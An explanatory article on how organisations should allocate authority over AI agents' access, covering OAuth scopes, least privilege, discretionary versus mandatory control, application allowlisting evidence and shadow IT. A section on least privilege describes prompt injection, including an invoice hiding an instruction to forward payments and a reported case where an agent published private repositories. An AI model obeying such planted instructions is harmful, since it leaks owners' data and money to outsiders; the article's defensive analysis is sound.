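# Who should decide what an AI agent is allowed to touch in an organisation

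## What it means to permit an agent to do something

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools and choosing its own steps. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail service, a file store, a database or a command line. An agent told to find out why some invoices don't match a company's records might search a mailbox, open attachments, query the accounting system and write to the people concerned, without anyone having specified that sequence beforehand. An organisation that uses agents has to decide which files they may read, which messages they may send and which records they may change, but it first has to settle who makes those decisions.

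Administrators can keep a central allowlist, a list of what may run or connect, and block everything else. Alternatively, the employee who uses the agent can choose its permissions, as people do when they install an app on a phone. Companies faced the same choice over ordinary programs long before agents existed, and many ended up combining the two approaches.

Suppose a finance employee at a firm of 2,000 people wants an agent to read the supplier invoices that arrive by email, check each one against the firm's ledger, and email the supplier when the amounts disagree. This one request involves at least half a dozen separate decisions about access.

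### How a tool call reaches a mailbox

A language model by itself only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a host program connects that text to other systems. The host gives the model a set of tool definitions, and the model outputs a structured request to use one of them. The host executes the request and adds the result to the model's input, where it may influence the next step. In the finance case, the host might list a mail-search tool. The model outputs a request to search for "invoice" within a date range, and the host runs the search and returns the matching messages as text. Each such request is a tool call, and a week's invoices could take hundreds of them.

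Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to discover and use outside services. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

The mail service checks a credential, a key or token that entitles the bearer to do certain things, but it cannot inspect the reasoning behind a request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can get its authority. The user can delegate her own, so that the agent acts on her behalf, or the organisation can issue the agent an identity with its own rights. An agent with delegated authority may be able to reach whatever the user can. If the agent has its own identity, somebody has to decide what it should reach, and an agent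 that serves several users could end up with more access than any one of them.

OAuth is the usual standard for delegation, and MCP also relies on it, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for NIST, the US standards agency. The employee agrees on a consent screen, and the agent's software receives a token instead of her password. The token carries scopes, labels such as "email.send" that limit what the software may do on her behalf. As *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out, scopes do not define what she herself may do. They are also coarse. Surapani and colleagues note that "email.send" specifies neither a recipient nor a task. An agent that holds it to query suppliers can use it to write to anyone.

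Parkinson and colleagues give an example of how much more access an agent can have than its task needs. A developer connects an assistant to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using an older type of token with broad access to repositories (the folders that hold each project). Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. The token unlocks about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access.

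### Available, permitted, granted, approved

When someone says an agent "can" send email, they may mean any of four things. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes them roughly as follows.

A tool is *available* if the host offers it to the model, whether or not a call to it should succeed. A *permission* is a rule that lets a named party perform a given operation on a given resource, such as letting the agent read messages in the invoices folder. A *grant* gives the agent part of the user's authority for one task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. For example, a grant for checking this month's invoices might let the agent read the folder and the supplier accounts, and write to suppliers whose figures don't match. An *approval* is a person's agreement, when the agent asks, to one particular action,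 such as sending a specific message to a specific supplier. Usage in the literature is looser. Parkinson and colleagues, for example, call any policy decision that confers permissions a grant. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a grant ends with its task, whereas a standing permission stays in force until someone remembers to remove it.

These often differ. The host may offer a delete-message tool that the mail service will refuse to run. The employee is allowed to email anyone, but that doesn't mean an agent checking invoices should be. Zhou and Zhang observe that access to a document need not include authority to send it on.

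They also describe how a restriction can be lost between the person who sets it and the service that enforces it. A user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy correctly records both the content and the recipient. The software that issues the credential then turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would also deliver the summary to Bob. Every component has followed its own rules, but the agent can send any number of messages when the user, reading the policy, would believe she had permitted only one.

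### Who decides, and when

The *resource owner* is the person or department responsible for a resource, such as the head of finance for the ledger. An *administrator* runs the firm's systems and can decide which agents connect at all. The *employee* chooses what to connect and what to ask for, as far as the systems allow.

The *vendor* that makes the agent sets some rules for every customer. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, call such rules product-level permissions and argue that they cannot be enough. A rule that lets agents send passport details only to the websites of recognised airlines would obstruct a traveller who wants to use a specialist booking service, yet would be too lax for someone who never wants the details shared. Similarly, a vendor is poorly placed to know which of a firm's suppliers may see which figures.

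An *automatic reviewer* is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls in place of a person. Users do not always know when one is at work. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". It created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. Michael and Roesner concluded that an automatic reviewer had stepped in, and that the user could switch it off only by blocking the tool. OpenAI's Codex had an explicit switch for automatic review, which was off by default and applied to every tool in the session or none.

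Any of these parties can decide at setup, at the start of a task, or at each action. A decision at setup takes little attention, but whoever makes it has to guess what the agent will need. A decision about a single action can take into account the actual recipient and text, but it requires an interruption. The idea of making a person stop and judge is old. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, so that human judgment about the need for access has a chance to enter. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine work where mistakes matter little and are easy to reverse, and stricter checks for everything else. By that test, looking up a ledger entry could have a standing permission, but emailing a supplier would need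 a stricter check because nobody can recall a delivered email.

### Discretionary and mandatory access control

Computer security has for decades had names for the two competing answers to who decides. Under discretionary access control, an object's owner, or whoever else controls it, decides who has access and what they may do, according to NIST's *discretionary access control (DAC)* glossary entry. Under mandatory access control, a central authority decides and the owner cannot override it. NIST's *mandatory access control (MAC)* entry gives a military example in which the owner of a piece of data does not choose who holds a top-secret clearance and cannot relabel a top-secret file as secret.

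The US Department of Defense (1985), in its criteria for judging whether computer systems were secure, defined discretionary control by a different feature, which is more relevant to agents. Under this definition, anyone who holds a permission can pass it on, perhaps indirectly, unless a mandatory rule prevents it. An employee does this when she connects an agent to her accounts. She doesn't own the ledger, and at most firms she doesn't own the mail in her inbox either. But she can read both, so she can let an agent read both, and the head of finance may never find out.

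User-chosen permissions are discretionary in this sense, and a central allowlist partly resembles mandatory control. However, strict mandatory control labels information by sensitivity and gives each person a clearance, whereas a list of approved software does not label the information. The same entry could let an approved agent read both the canteen menu and the payroll.

The Department of Defense required both mandatory and discretionary controls for classified material. The mandatory rules kept out anyone without the right clearance, and the discretionary controls restricted each file to people who needed it. The equivalent for agents is a limit that administrators set and users cannot widen, within which users choose what to permit. Parkinson and colleagues propose an arrangement of this kind, in which an agent's owner sets an "envelope" of authority that the agent can draw on, and the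 organisation's security staff set a ceiling on that envelope.

### Least privilege and prompt injection

Whoever decides what an agent may touch, the standard principle is least privilege, which means giving it only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also recommended starting from no access and listing what to allow. A mistake in such a list tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed for a long time. Central allowlists rest on the same reasoning.

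In practice, organisations rarely come close to granting only the privilege a job needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. They also cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents picked a more powerful tool than the job required in over 30% of cases.

Agents make the principle of least privilege both harder to apply and easier to break. Booth and colleagues asked the public how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Zhou and Zhang add that the smallest set of permissions an agent needs depends on its plan, which lists of permissions don't seem to show. An agent that compares invoices on the firm's own machines needs no permission to disclose them, but one that sends them to an outside analysis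 service does. Every permission may be necessary for that second plan, even though the task never required the plan.

Prompt injection makes the principle urgent. It is the planting of text in content an agent reads, to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. It can work because a language model takes in instructions and data together, without a firm boundary between them. An inbox is an obvious target, since the agent has to read it and strangers can write to it. An attacker could send the finance employee's firm an invoice with an instruction in small type to forward last quarter's payments to some address. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case on GitHub in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

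Security researchers call the general pattern the confused deputy problem, in which a party with legitimate authority is tricked into using it for someone else. Withholding the authority helps, but checking the credential doesn't, because the credential is valid. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented the GitHub attack. However, the developer's next task might well have required permission to write code.

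They also highlight the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The danger comes from an agent having all three, so someone who reviews permissions one at a time could approve each one and miss it. The finance agent needs all three to do its job, because the ledger is private, the invoices come from outsiders, and the task ends with an email.

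### The finance task, decision by decision

| Step | What somebody has to permit | Who could decide | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the agent | The vendor's software holds credentials for the firm's mail and accounting systems | Administrator, or the employee on a consent screen | Setup |
| Read invoices | Reading one folder, or the whole mailbox | Employee, mailbox owner or administrator | Setup or start of task |
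| Process them on the vendor's servers | Disclosing invoice contents to an outside company | Administrator or head of finance | Setup |
| Check the ledger | Reading supplier accounts, or all accounts, without changing them | Head of finance or administrator | Setup or start of task |
| Email a supplier | Sending certain content to certain addresses | Employee, administrator or automatic reviewer | Start of task or each message |
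| Act on the reply | Changing a record, such as a supplier's bank details | Head of finance, or a second employee | Each action, if at all |

The email step involves more than its row shows, because somebody also has to decide where the address comes from. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent make a choice already within its authority from information that would enlarge that authority. A trusted directory can identify the address of a permitted recipient. Following an instruction in a document to copy in another person would widen the agent's authority, which a document cannot do. The agent can reasonably take the address from the firm's own supplier record, but should not take a new one from the invoice it is querying. The email's content needs a limit too, because the ledger that shows what the firm owes this supplier also shows what it pays the supplier's competitors.

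Changing bank details lies outside what the employee asked for, but a reply from a supplier or a fraudster may well request it. Accounting has long used separation of function as a safeguard, so that no single person may carry out certain sequences of steps alone. *Commercial Security* sets out the view of the researchers Clark and Wilson that this is an important protection, and that most businesses care more about whether their records are true than whether they stay secret. If the firm already divides invoice checking from payment, an agent working on this employee's delegated authority cannot release payments, because she cannot. An agent with its own identity that works for the whole department could be allowed to do both, and somebody would then have to rebuild the division in the agent's permissions.

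## Central allowlists and how well they worked for applications

Application allowlisting, which lets only programs on a central list run on an organisation's computers, is the closest precedent for a central list of what agents may do. Older documents call it whitelisting, and the Australian government calls it application control. Government security agencies have recommended it since at least 2010. However, many organisations have struggled to keep a list working, and the available evidence does not separate the list's effect from that of other security measures.

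*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for NIST, explains the appeal of allowlists by comparing them with antivirus software, which blocks programs known to be malicious and lets everything else run. If someone emails the finance employee a newly written malicious program disguised as an invoice, antivirus software may not recognise it. An allowlist would still block it, because nobody has approved it. The list also keeps out software that isn't malicious but is unlicensed or won't be kept up to date.

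### How a computer recognises an approved program

The way each entry on the list identifies a program determines how easily an attacker can bypass the entry and how often somebody has to update it.

The simplest method is to approve everything in a folder. This is weak by itself, because anyone who can put a file in the folder can run it. It is stronger if only administrators can add files there. Its practical advantage is that a new version of a program needs no new entry. File names and file sizes are poor identifiers, since an attacker can copy both.

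Administrators can also approve a publisher. Many software companies sign their programs so that a computer can check who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since. An administrator can approve the company that makes the finance department's accounting software, for example, and leave the entry alone until the company changes its signing key. But the entry covers everything the company makes, including products the firm doesn't want and old versions with known security flaws. Sedgewick and colleagues also noted in 2015 that many files had no signature.

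The most exact method uses a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. A hash identifies one version of one file, whatever its name and wherever it is stored. When the file is updated, the new version has a different hash, so the computer blocks it until somebody adds the new hash to the allowlist. The old version, which may be vulnerable, can still run until somebody removes its hash.

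Sedgewick and colleagues favour combining signatures with hashes, though they admit the upkeep can be a significant burden. CISA's *Application Whitelisting (AWL)*, an undated planning guide from the US government's cyber security agency, recommends starting with whichever methods are easy and working towards hashes. It also describes rules for what a program may do once it is running, such as start other programs or write to the disk. Hashes and signatures are used only to decide whether a program may start.

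Programs also load other files, including libraries, scripts, macros and browser extensions. Allowlisting products differ in how many of these they check, and some can only allow all scripts in a given language or block them all. In a finance department, for example, a spreadsheet may contain macros, which are small programs. A list that covered only main program files would allow the spreadsheet software and leave the macros unchecked.

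Official sources disagree about what counts as an allowlist. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing application control* (2011) sets the standard that only approved applications can run. Australian guidance reproduced in a Microsoft slide deck therefore excludes online checks of a program's reputation and portals from which employees can install approved programs. But CISA lists reputation checks as a type of allowlisting, and Sedgewick and colleagues say that an organisation's own app store is effectively an allowlist for phones. The claim about phones seems right if the store is the phone's only source of apps. On an ordinary office computer, employees could ignore the portal and install a program from somewhere else.

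### From watching to blocking

To draw up the first list, administrators can take details of known good programs from a vendor and add the firm's own, or they can scan a newly built computer that no employee has used. Scanning a computer in daily use risks approving malware that is already on it.

They then run the allowlisting software in audit mode, in which every program still runs and the system keeps a log. The log might show that three people at our 2,000-person firm use an old tax program, unknown to the IT department, at the end of each quarter. The firm can then avoid blocking the program when they need it to file a tax return. But audit mode doesn't stop any program, including malware, so a firm that never leaves it has an inventory of its software but no protection.

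CISA divides the move to blocking into five stages. In the first two, training and initial deployment, the system only raises alerts. In the third, it blocks unlisted programs unless the employee confirms that she wants to run them. In the fourth, she has to ask IT support to allow the program, and in the fifth she can only make a formal appeal. Administrators use the alerts and requests from the earlier stages to refine the rules, so the decisions employees make in the third stage help to shape the list.

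Some organisations may never go further than that. Sedgewick and colleagues describe a mode in which the system asks the user, or in some cases an administrator, about any program on neither the approved list nor the prohibited list. When the system asks the user, users in effect choose what to permit, with some central exceptions. Google has also given employees a lasting role by letting them vote on which software to allow.

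A computer may block a patched program as unknown software, so most products let administrators name trusted updaters, such as the firm's patching software, whose files go onto the list automatically. Administrators can give the same status to certain publishers, network locations or people. Patches fail to run if administrators trust too few of these parties, but trusting too many lets programs onto the list without anyone having judged them. Administrators are then partly choosing who else can add to the central list. Sedgewick and colleagues suggest rejecting a product if someone would have to switch it off to install security updates.

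Because the rules will never fit every case, Sedgewick and colleagues recommend having a process for granting waivers, and administrators ready to correct the list by hand when it blocks something legitimate. CISA advises organisations to work out beforehand how long each part of the business could cope with a wrongly blocked program, and what IT support is available outside office hours. Both guides recommend starting with a small part of the organisation. Some employees still find the allowlisting software and disable it, which Sedgewick and colleagues call a typical problem, so many products run in a stealth mode that users can't readily detect.

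### The Australian estimates

The most impressive figures in favour of allowlisting come from Australia. The Defence Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, ranked 35 security measures by effectiveness in *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2011). The top four were, in order, patching applications, patching operating systems, limiting the number of users with administrative privileges, and application allowlisting. The agency estimated that these four together would have prevented at least 70% of the intrusions it analysed and responded to in 2009, and at least 85% of those in 2010. *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012), published under the agency's present name, the Australian Signals Directorate, also gave a figure of at least 85% for 2011.

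These are retrospective judgements. The analysts had responded to the intrusions themselves, so they were well placed to judge whether the four measures would have stopped each one, but they didn't compare organisations that had the measures with organisations that didn't. They could also count only detected intrusions, and an intruder skilled enough to get past an allowlist may also have been skilled enough to avoid detection.

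The bigger difficulty is that the estimate covers all four measures together, so it doesn't show how much the allowlist adds. If the four would have stopped 85 of 100 intrusions, patching and limits on privileges might have stopped 80 of those without the allowlist, which would then add only five. They might instead have stopped only 30, in which case the allowlist would add 55. Both cases fit the published figure. The measures also depend on one another. An employee with administrative privileges may be able to turn off the allowlisting software or put a new program into an approved folder, so the list works best where few people have such privileges.

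The agency had a technical reason for including allowlisting. It divided an intrusion into three stages: running malicious code, spreading through the network, and taking data out. Allowlisting was the only one of the 35 measures with an unqualified "yes" for all three. By October 2012 the agency had moved it from fourth place to first. But the same 2012 document attributed the intrusions behind the 85% figure to adversaries using unsophisticated techniques, and said that the package would protect against "low to moderately sophisticated" attempts.

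In *Prevention of Ransomware Execution in Enterprise Environment on Windows OS*, Turaev, Zavarsky and Swar (2018) tested three allowlisting products on virtual Windows machines against ransomware from real attacks. They found the products promising and effective at blocking it. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it is little guide to how an allowlist would fare in an office, where employees may need unfamiliar programs at short notice.

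### What insurance data add

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of real organisations facing real attackers, 11 from industry and seven from academia. It extracted 128 variables relating security measures to outcomes such as insurance claims and ransomware incidents. One of the largest effects came from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared firms' answers to a questionnaire with their claims. Firms that used "hardening techniques" were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The next largest effect in Marsh's data was for managing privileged accounts, at 2.92 times.

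The 5.58 figure is for hardening and is not a reliable estimate for allowlisting, although both restrict what a computer can do. Hardening is a broad term for reducing the ways into a system, for example by closing network ports. Marsh asked firms only whether they did it, so a firm with an allowlist may or may not have been counting the list when it answered yes. The Australian scheme treats hardening applications and controlling which ones run as two separate measures. Woods and Seymour do not rank allowlisting separately.

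Their data are also mostly correlational, and Marsh tested each measure without adjusting for the others. Woods and Seymour give an example of how this can mislead. In another study, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) paid the ransom, against 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication has no obvious effect on whether a firm can recover its files. More likely, firms with good security tend to have both the authentication and a way to recover. The same would probably apply to allowlisting, because a firm that can name every program it uses is likely to be well organised in other ways.

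However, the lack of a figure for allowlisting isn't evidence that it fails. Many of the studies relied on scanning firms' networks from outside, where it's hard to see whether a firm's laptops have an allowlist. Woods and Seymour warn that researchers have studied what is easy to measure.

Their findings on patching bear more directly on the Australian estimates. Prompt patching was consistently the second most effective measure across the studies, behind reducing the ways into a system. Two of Australia's top four measures were patching, so it may well have produced a good part of the package's benefit. One insurer found that firms running software no longer supported by its maker were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim. A neglected allowlist could make this problem worse by continuing to approve old versions and blocking their replacements.

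Woods and Seymour concluded that how an organisation implements a measure matters more than whether it has the measure. Their main example is again multi-factor authentication, which cut the risk of compromise by 99% in a study of individual Microsoft accounts but had the smallest effect of the 11 measures in Marsh's data on whole organisations. Inconsistent roll-out or more capable attackers targeting Marsh's clients could explain the difference. The implementation of allowlists varies at least as much. Two firms could both truthfully tell an insurer that they have an allowlist, even if one approves exact versions of programs and reviews them every month while the other approves a folder that every employee can write to.

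### Uptake in the Australian government

Australia has also tried requiring allowlists. The agency's top four measures grew into the Essential Eight, which are rated at maturity levels from 0 to 3. Since July 2022, a large class of federal bodies has had to reach Maturity Level 2 on all eight. *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) reports how many had done so, based mainly on a survey that 94% of federal bodies answered. The table shows its results for the original four measures beside the costs and user resistance that the Defence Signals Directorate expected in 2011.

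| Measure | User resistance | Upfront cost | Maintenance cost | Level 2 or higher, 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | Low | High | High | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Patch operating systems | Low | Medium | Medium | 46% | 51% | 62% |
| Restrict administrative privileges | Medium | Medium | Low | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Application allowlisting | Medium | High | Medium | 57% | 36% | 48% |

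The fall in allowlisting from 57% to 36% mostly reflects a stricter test. In November 2023 the agency began requiring bodies at Level 2 to review their allowlist rules every year. It also required them to block the applications on a list recommended by Microsoft, a requirement that had previously applied only at Level 3. A body that changed nothing could therefore drop below Level 2.

The Australian Signals Directorate gave two reasons for the change. Its assessments had shown how bodies were implementing the measures in practice, and attackers were increasingly "living off the land", using programs already on a computer instead of their own malware. This suggests that the 57% figure had overstated how well protected the bodies were. By 2024–25 the share had recovered to 48%, as more bodies adopted the new requirements.

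About half of these bodies met the standard three years after it became compulsory for many of them. The bodies reported their own progress and could count an alternative measure if it gave equivalent protection, so some of the 48% may not run a full allowlist. The survey doesn't show whether those at Level 2 suffered fewer intrusions. Fifty-nine per cent of bodies reported that old technology had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight. The agency is due to deliver its 2026 report by the end of the year.

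Australia has started to move away from fixed lists of measures. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials*, launched on October 15, 2026, succeeds the Essential Eight, although existing obligations stand until regulators change them. According to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), it gives organisations more freedom in how they achieve security outcomes and rates different areas of their operations separately. The Queensland Government's *Essential Eight guideline* had already adopted an approach based on each control's effectiveness, because the state found the maturity levels inflexible. This shift fits Woods and Seymour's doubts about mandating specific measures, but it requires more judgement from assessors. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, warned in a media release quoted by Information Age that the success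 of the new guidelines would depend on the people carrying them out.

### Where allowlists fail

Australia's 2023 changes dealt with two general weaknesses of allowlists. One is that an approved program can still do harm. The list controls whether a program may start, but most kinds of entry don't control who directs it or why. An attacker who gains control of an approved program can do whatever that program can do. This resembles the confused deputy problem that prompt injection creates for agents. It helps to block the approved programs that attackers misuse most, but administrators may need some of them.

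Lists also go out of date. Employees quickly complain when a program they have started to need is missing from the list. Nobody is likely to complain when an old version stays on the list after the vendor has fixed a flaw, which may be why the agency now requires an annual review. Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice mistakes in a list of what to allow, but this works only for missing entries, not for those that should have been removed.

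A central list gives attackers a valuable target. Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises a trusted publisher or updater could then compromise the allowlisting system and the computers that rely on it. Something similar happened in 2013 to Bit9, which sold allowlisting software. Intruders obtained a certificate that Bit9 used to sign programs and signed malware with it. The malware reached some of Bit9's customers, whose systems trusted the signature. Bit9 said it had failed to install its own product on some of its computers. Without a central list, an attacker might have had to deceive each customer separately.

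### The cost of keeping a list, and where it is lowest

In its guide, CISA endorses application allowlisting (AWL) but says there appear to be "fewer successful AWL implementations than horror stories or failed attempts". It attributes success mainly to resources and to whether the organisation is ready for the restrictions. It found that organisations without the right skills at the right time tend to get no further than the initial deployment, which usually gives minimal protection against outside threats.

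Staffing is the main cost of a central allowlist. CISA describes three kinds of staff it needs. Some run the allowlisting software, which has to be a permanent assignment. Others analyse alerts and improve the rules, and more of them are needed whenever the list is extended to a new part of the organisation. The hardest to find are experts on the organisation's most important systems, who are also in demand for other work. A firm can spend less on staff by buying a more expensive product that is easier to configure, or spend less on software by using the tools already in its operating system and employing people who understand them.

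In CISA's comparison of methods, the more exact lists, based on hashes or behaviour, take the most resources to refine and disrupt work more if nobody refines them. Approving the publishers that an operating system already recognises takes little effort, but to cover every program this way, the organisation has to sign the remaining software itself. These ratings are relative, and neither CISA nor Sedgewick and colleagues estimate the hours or money involved. Sedgewick and colleagues argue that a list which takes more work may be cheaper in the long run if it prevents incidents that would be expensive to clean up. This is plausible, but they give no figures to support it.

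The burden an allowlist places on users also depends on what it covers. In 2011 the Defence Signals Directorate expected medium resistance from users to a list of approved programs, but high resistance to lists of approved web domains or email attachment types. A person may use the same dozen programs for years while visiting new websites and receiving new kinds of file every week.

For the same reason, allowlists suit some computers much better than others. Sedgewick and colleagues give the example of a public kiosk that needs only a web browser and some security software. Its list is short and hardly ever changes, and nobody using the kiosk has a legitimate reason to install anything. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend allowlisting for specialised machines at high risk, where security matters more than flexibility. For centrally managed office computers, they advise weighing the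 benefit against the disruption. They consider allowlisting generally infeasible for home and small-office computers without central management.

Allowlisting can cause problems even on systems with a narrow purpose. Industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery, use only certain software, so in some cases their allowlists are easier to write than one for a varied office network. But these systems have to keep working even during an attack, and a list that wrongly blocks a program could stop them. They also often use unusual platforms that allowlisting products may not support.

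Much of a phone's value lies in how easily its user can get new apps, and Sedgewick and colleagues thought in 2015 that keeping an allowlist for phones might be prohibitively difficult. An organisation's own app store reduces the work, because administrators approve each app once instead of configuring thousands of phones to recognise it.

CISA likewise advises starting with computers that share the same setup and rarely change, and with departments used to restrictions. It adds that most success stories came from organisations that introduced allowlisting during a major technology upgrade or while recovering from a serious breach. They were rebuilding their computers anyway, so somebody had already decided which software belonged on them. The finance employee's firm could probably manage allowlisting on the machines that print cheques or scan incoming post. It would have more trouble with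 its analysts' laptops, because analysts may need programs at short notice that nobody had anticipated.

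## How employees work around restrictions, and what follows

An analyst who needs a program today that isn't on the approved list may not wait until next week for an administrator to approve it. Critics of central lists argue that such employees work around the list where administrators can't see, so a strict list leaves an organisation less safe than a lenient one. Several studies show that employees do work around restrictions, but there is much less evidence that lenient rules would make the organisation safer.

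### Workarounds, shadow IT and shadow security

A workaround is a way of getting work done that avoids an official rule or control. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, define workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal procedures or workflow". Shadow IT is software, devices or services that people use for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, added the term shadow security for what employees do to protect information their own way when they think they can't comply with the official rules.

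Suppose the finance employee's firm has not approved any agent for checking invoices. If she knows this but signs up for one anyway and gives it the invoices, she is working around the rule, and the agent is shadow IT. If she first removes the suppliers' bank details because she worries about where they might end up, the removal is shadow security. She is trying to protect the firm, though she may have misjudged the risk, since the prices could be just as sensitive.

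An employee who uses an unapproved agent to leak invoices and hurt the firm is committing sabotage. One who has never heard of the rule isn't knowingly breaking it, although her agent still counts as shadow IT. An administrator reading a log of unapproved connections might not be able to tell which employee is which, but they call for different responses. Explaining the rule may be enough for someone who didn't know it, but it won't help someone who knows the rule and can't do her job under it.

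### What employees of one multinational did

Kirlappos and colleagues analysed 118 interviews with US and UK employees of a large multinational company. The employees' jobs ranged from customer service to finance and network maintenance. The interviewers asked about the company's security policies but did not press anyone to admit breaking them.

Most of the employees seemed to care about security. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 47 said security procedures slowed their work, and 53 said a security mechanism had blocked a task. Forty-three said they had gone outside the rules when this happened.

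Employees who worked around restrictions often tried to limit the risk. Thirty-seven wrote down passwords for accounts they seldom used and took some care to protect the paper. One employee who had no encrypted memory stick moved files on an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards, but admitted that this wasn't perfect. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that such habits create a false sense of security, because employees' understanding of the risks may be incomplete.

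Delay was a common cause of workarounds. Thirty-eight people said that slow IT support had sometimes forced them to devise their own solutions, and 13 described employees using colleagues' accounts while they waited for their own. One new team member waited about four months for system access and got it when he was about to leave. A more lenient rule would not have helped him, because he was evidently already entitled to access and was waiting for somebody to process his request.

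Employees learned much of the company's central policy second-hand. Fifty-seven said they talked to their manager or colleagues to work out what security messages meant, and 29 said managers decided who could see which data. The three managers in the study had received no security training. Different teams could therefore end up with different versions of the same policy.

These numbers count the people who raised a point in conversation, not how often anyone broke a rule. The employees had also volunteered after reading about the study in a company newsletter, which may have attracted people interested in security.

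### Shadow IT where installing software is easy

*Who is the IT Department Anyway* (van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) studied a professional services company in the Netherlands with more than 5,000 employees. The company's written policy was much stricter than its technical control. Under the policy, employees were supposed to use company tools for work, but they could install other software on company computers after typing in a reason. The company regularly checked installed software against a blocklist and emailed anyone with a prohibited program.

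Van Acken and colleagues invited about 2,000 employees to take a survey in spring 2023 and analysed 450 responses. Up to 63% reported using shadow IT, depending on the kind and what they used it for. These figures include personal use of work computers, so they overstate how much company work went through unapproved tools. About a quarter of respondents used private devices or personal email.

The researchers then interviewed 32 employees, most of whom worked directly with clients. Ten said they needed a function that the approved tools lacked, eight used a program out of habit, and four had clients who required it. Five described shadow IT as a way around an obstacle, such as a blocked website.

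Employees could use an online service desk to request approval for a program, and the desk checked things like its licence and vendor, but they seem to have done so rarely. One manager didn't know who the IT department was, and saw a request to it as "a negotiation you need to win", because a refusal might make the client's work impossible.

Van Acken and colleagues sorted the interviewees' attitudes into ten mindsets, four cautious and six that made people readier to take risks. The most common cautious mindset, held by seventeen people, was wanting to avoid bad consequences. Others drew on technical knowledge or long experience, or left the risk with the client, for example by working on the client's laptop.

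The most common risk-taking mindset, held by 11 people, was that security is common sense and needs little discussion. Six believed the company already supplied everything they needed, even though some of the tools they used were unapproved. Six assumed the company's systems would detect anything dangerous. Five pointed to years of use without trouble, five bent rules to get work done, and four chose free tools. Since 23 of the 32 expressed a cautious mindset and 22 a risk-taking one, at least 13 must have expressed both.

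The usual picture of shadow IT, a productive employee obstructed by the IT department, fits the people who bent rules to meet a deadline and probably many of those who lacked a function they needed. It doesn't fit someone who thinks that IT is watching and would have said something by now. Seventeen of the 32 were unfamiliar with the relevant policy, so some of this company's shadow IT probably came from ignorance. But 23 associated shadow IT with data leaks, and this general awareness of the risk had not been enough to change what they did. Some realised during the interview that their own behaviour probably broke the rules.

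### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) offered an explanation of why people who accept the need for security still break its rules. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies and concluded that each person weighs the costs and benefits of complying to herself, which may differ from those to the company. The costs include ones she expects but hasn't yet incurred. Her compliance declines once it takes more effort than she is willing to make, a limit the paper calls her compliance budget.

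Suppose the finance employee will put up with 30 minutes of security work a week. Logging in to systems and encrypting files takes her 20 minutes. The firm now requires her to request approval for every new spreadsheet macro, which takes another 25. She is 15 minutes over her limit, so she cuts something, and she may well choose whatever is easiest to skip. If she stops encrypting files, the new rule has weakened an older one that had been working.

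The theory implies that an organisation should ask employees to spend effort where it matters most, not on trivial rules. Beautement and colleagues also thought that organisations could move the point at which people stop complying if they understood how employees decide whether to comply. Some rules hardly use up the budget. Nineteen of the employees whom Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed said they behaved securely when it took little effort or was part of another process. For example, nobody had a permanent desk in one new wing of the company's offices, so people had to clear away their papers every evening anyway.

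The limited time and effort an employee can give to managing an agent would have to cover both her requests to administrators and the decisions the agent asks her to make. Moving decisions from administrators to employees may save her the wait for an answer, but it gives her more to judge.

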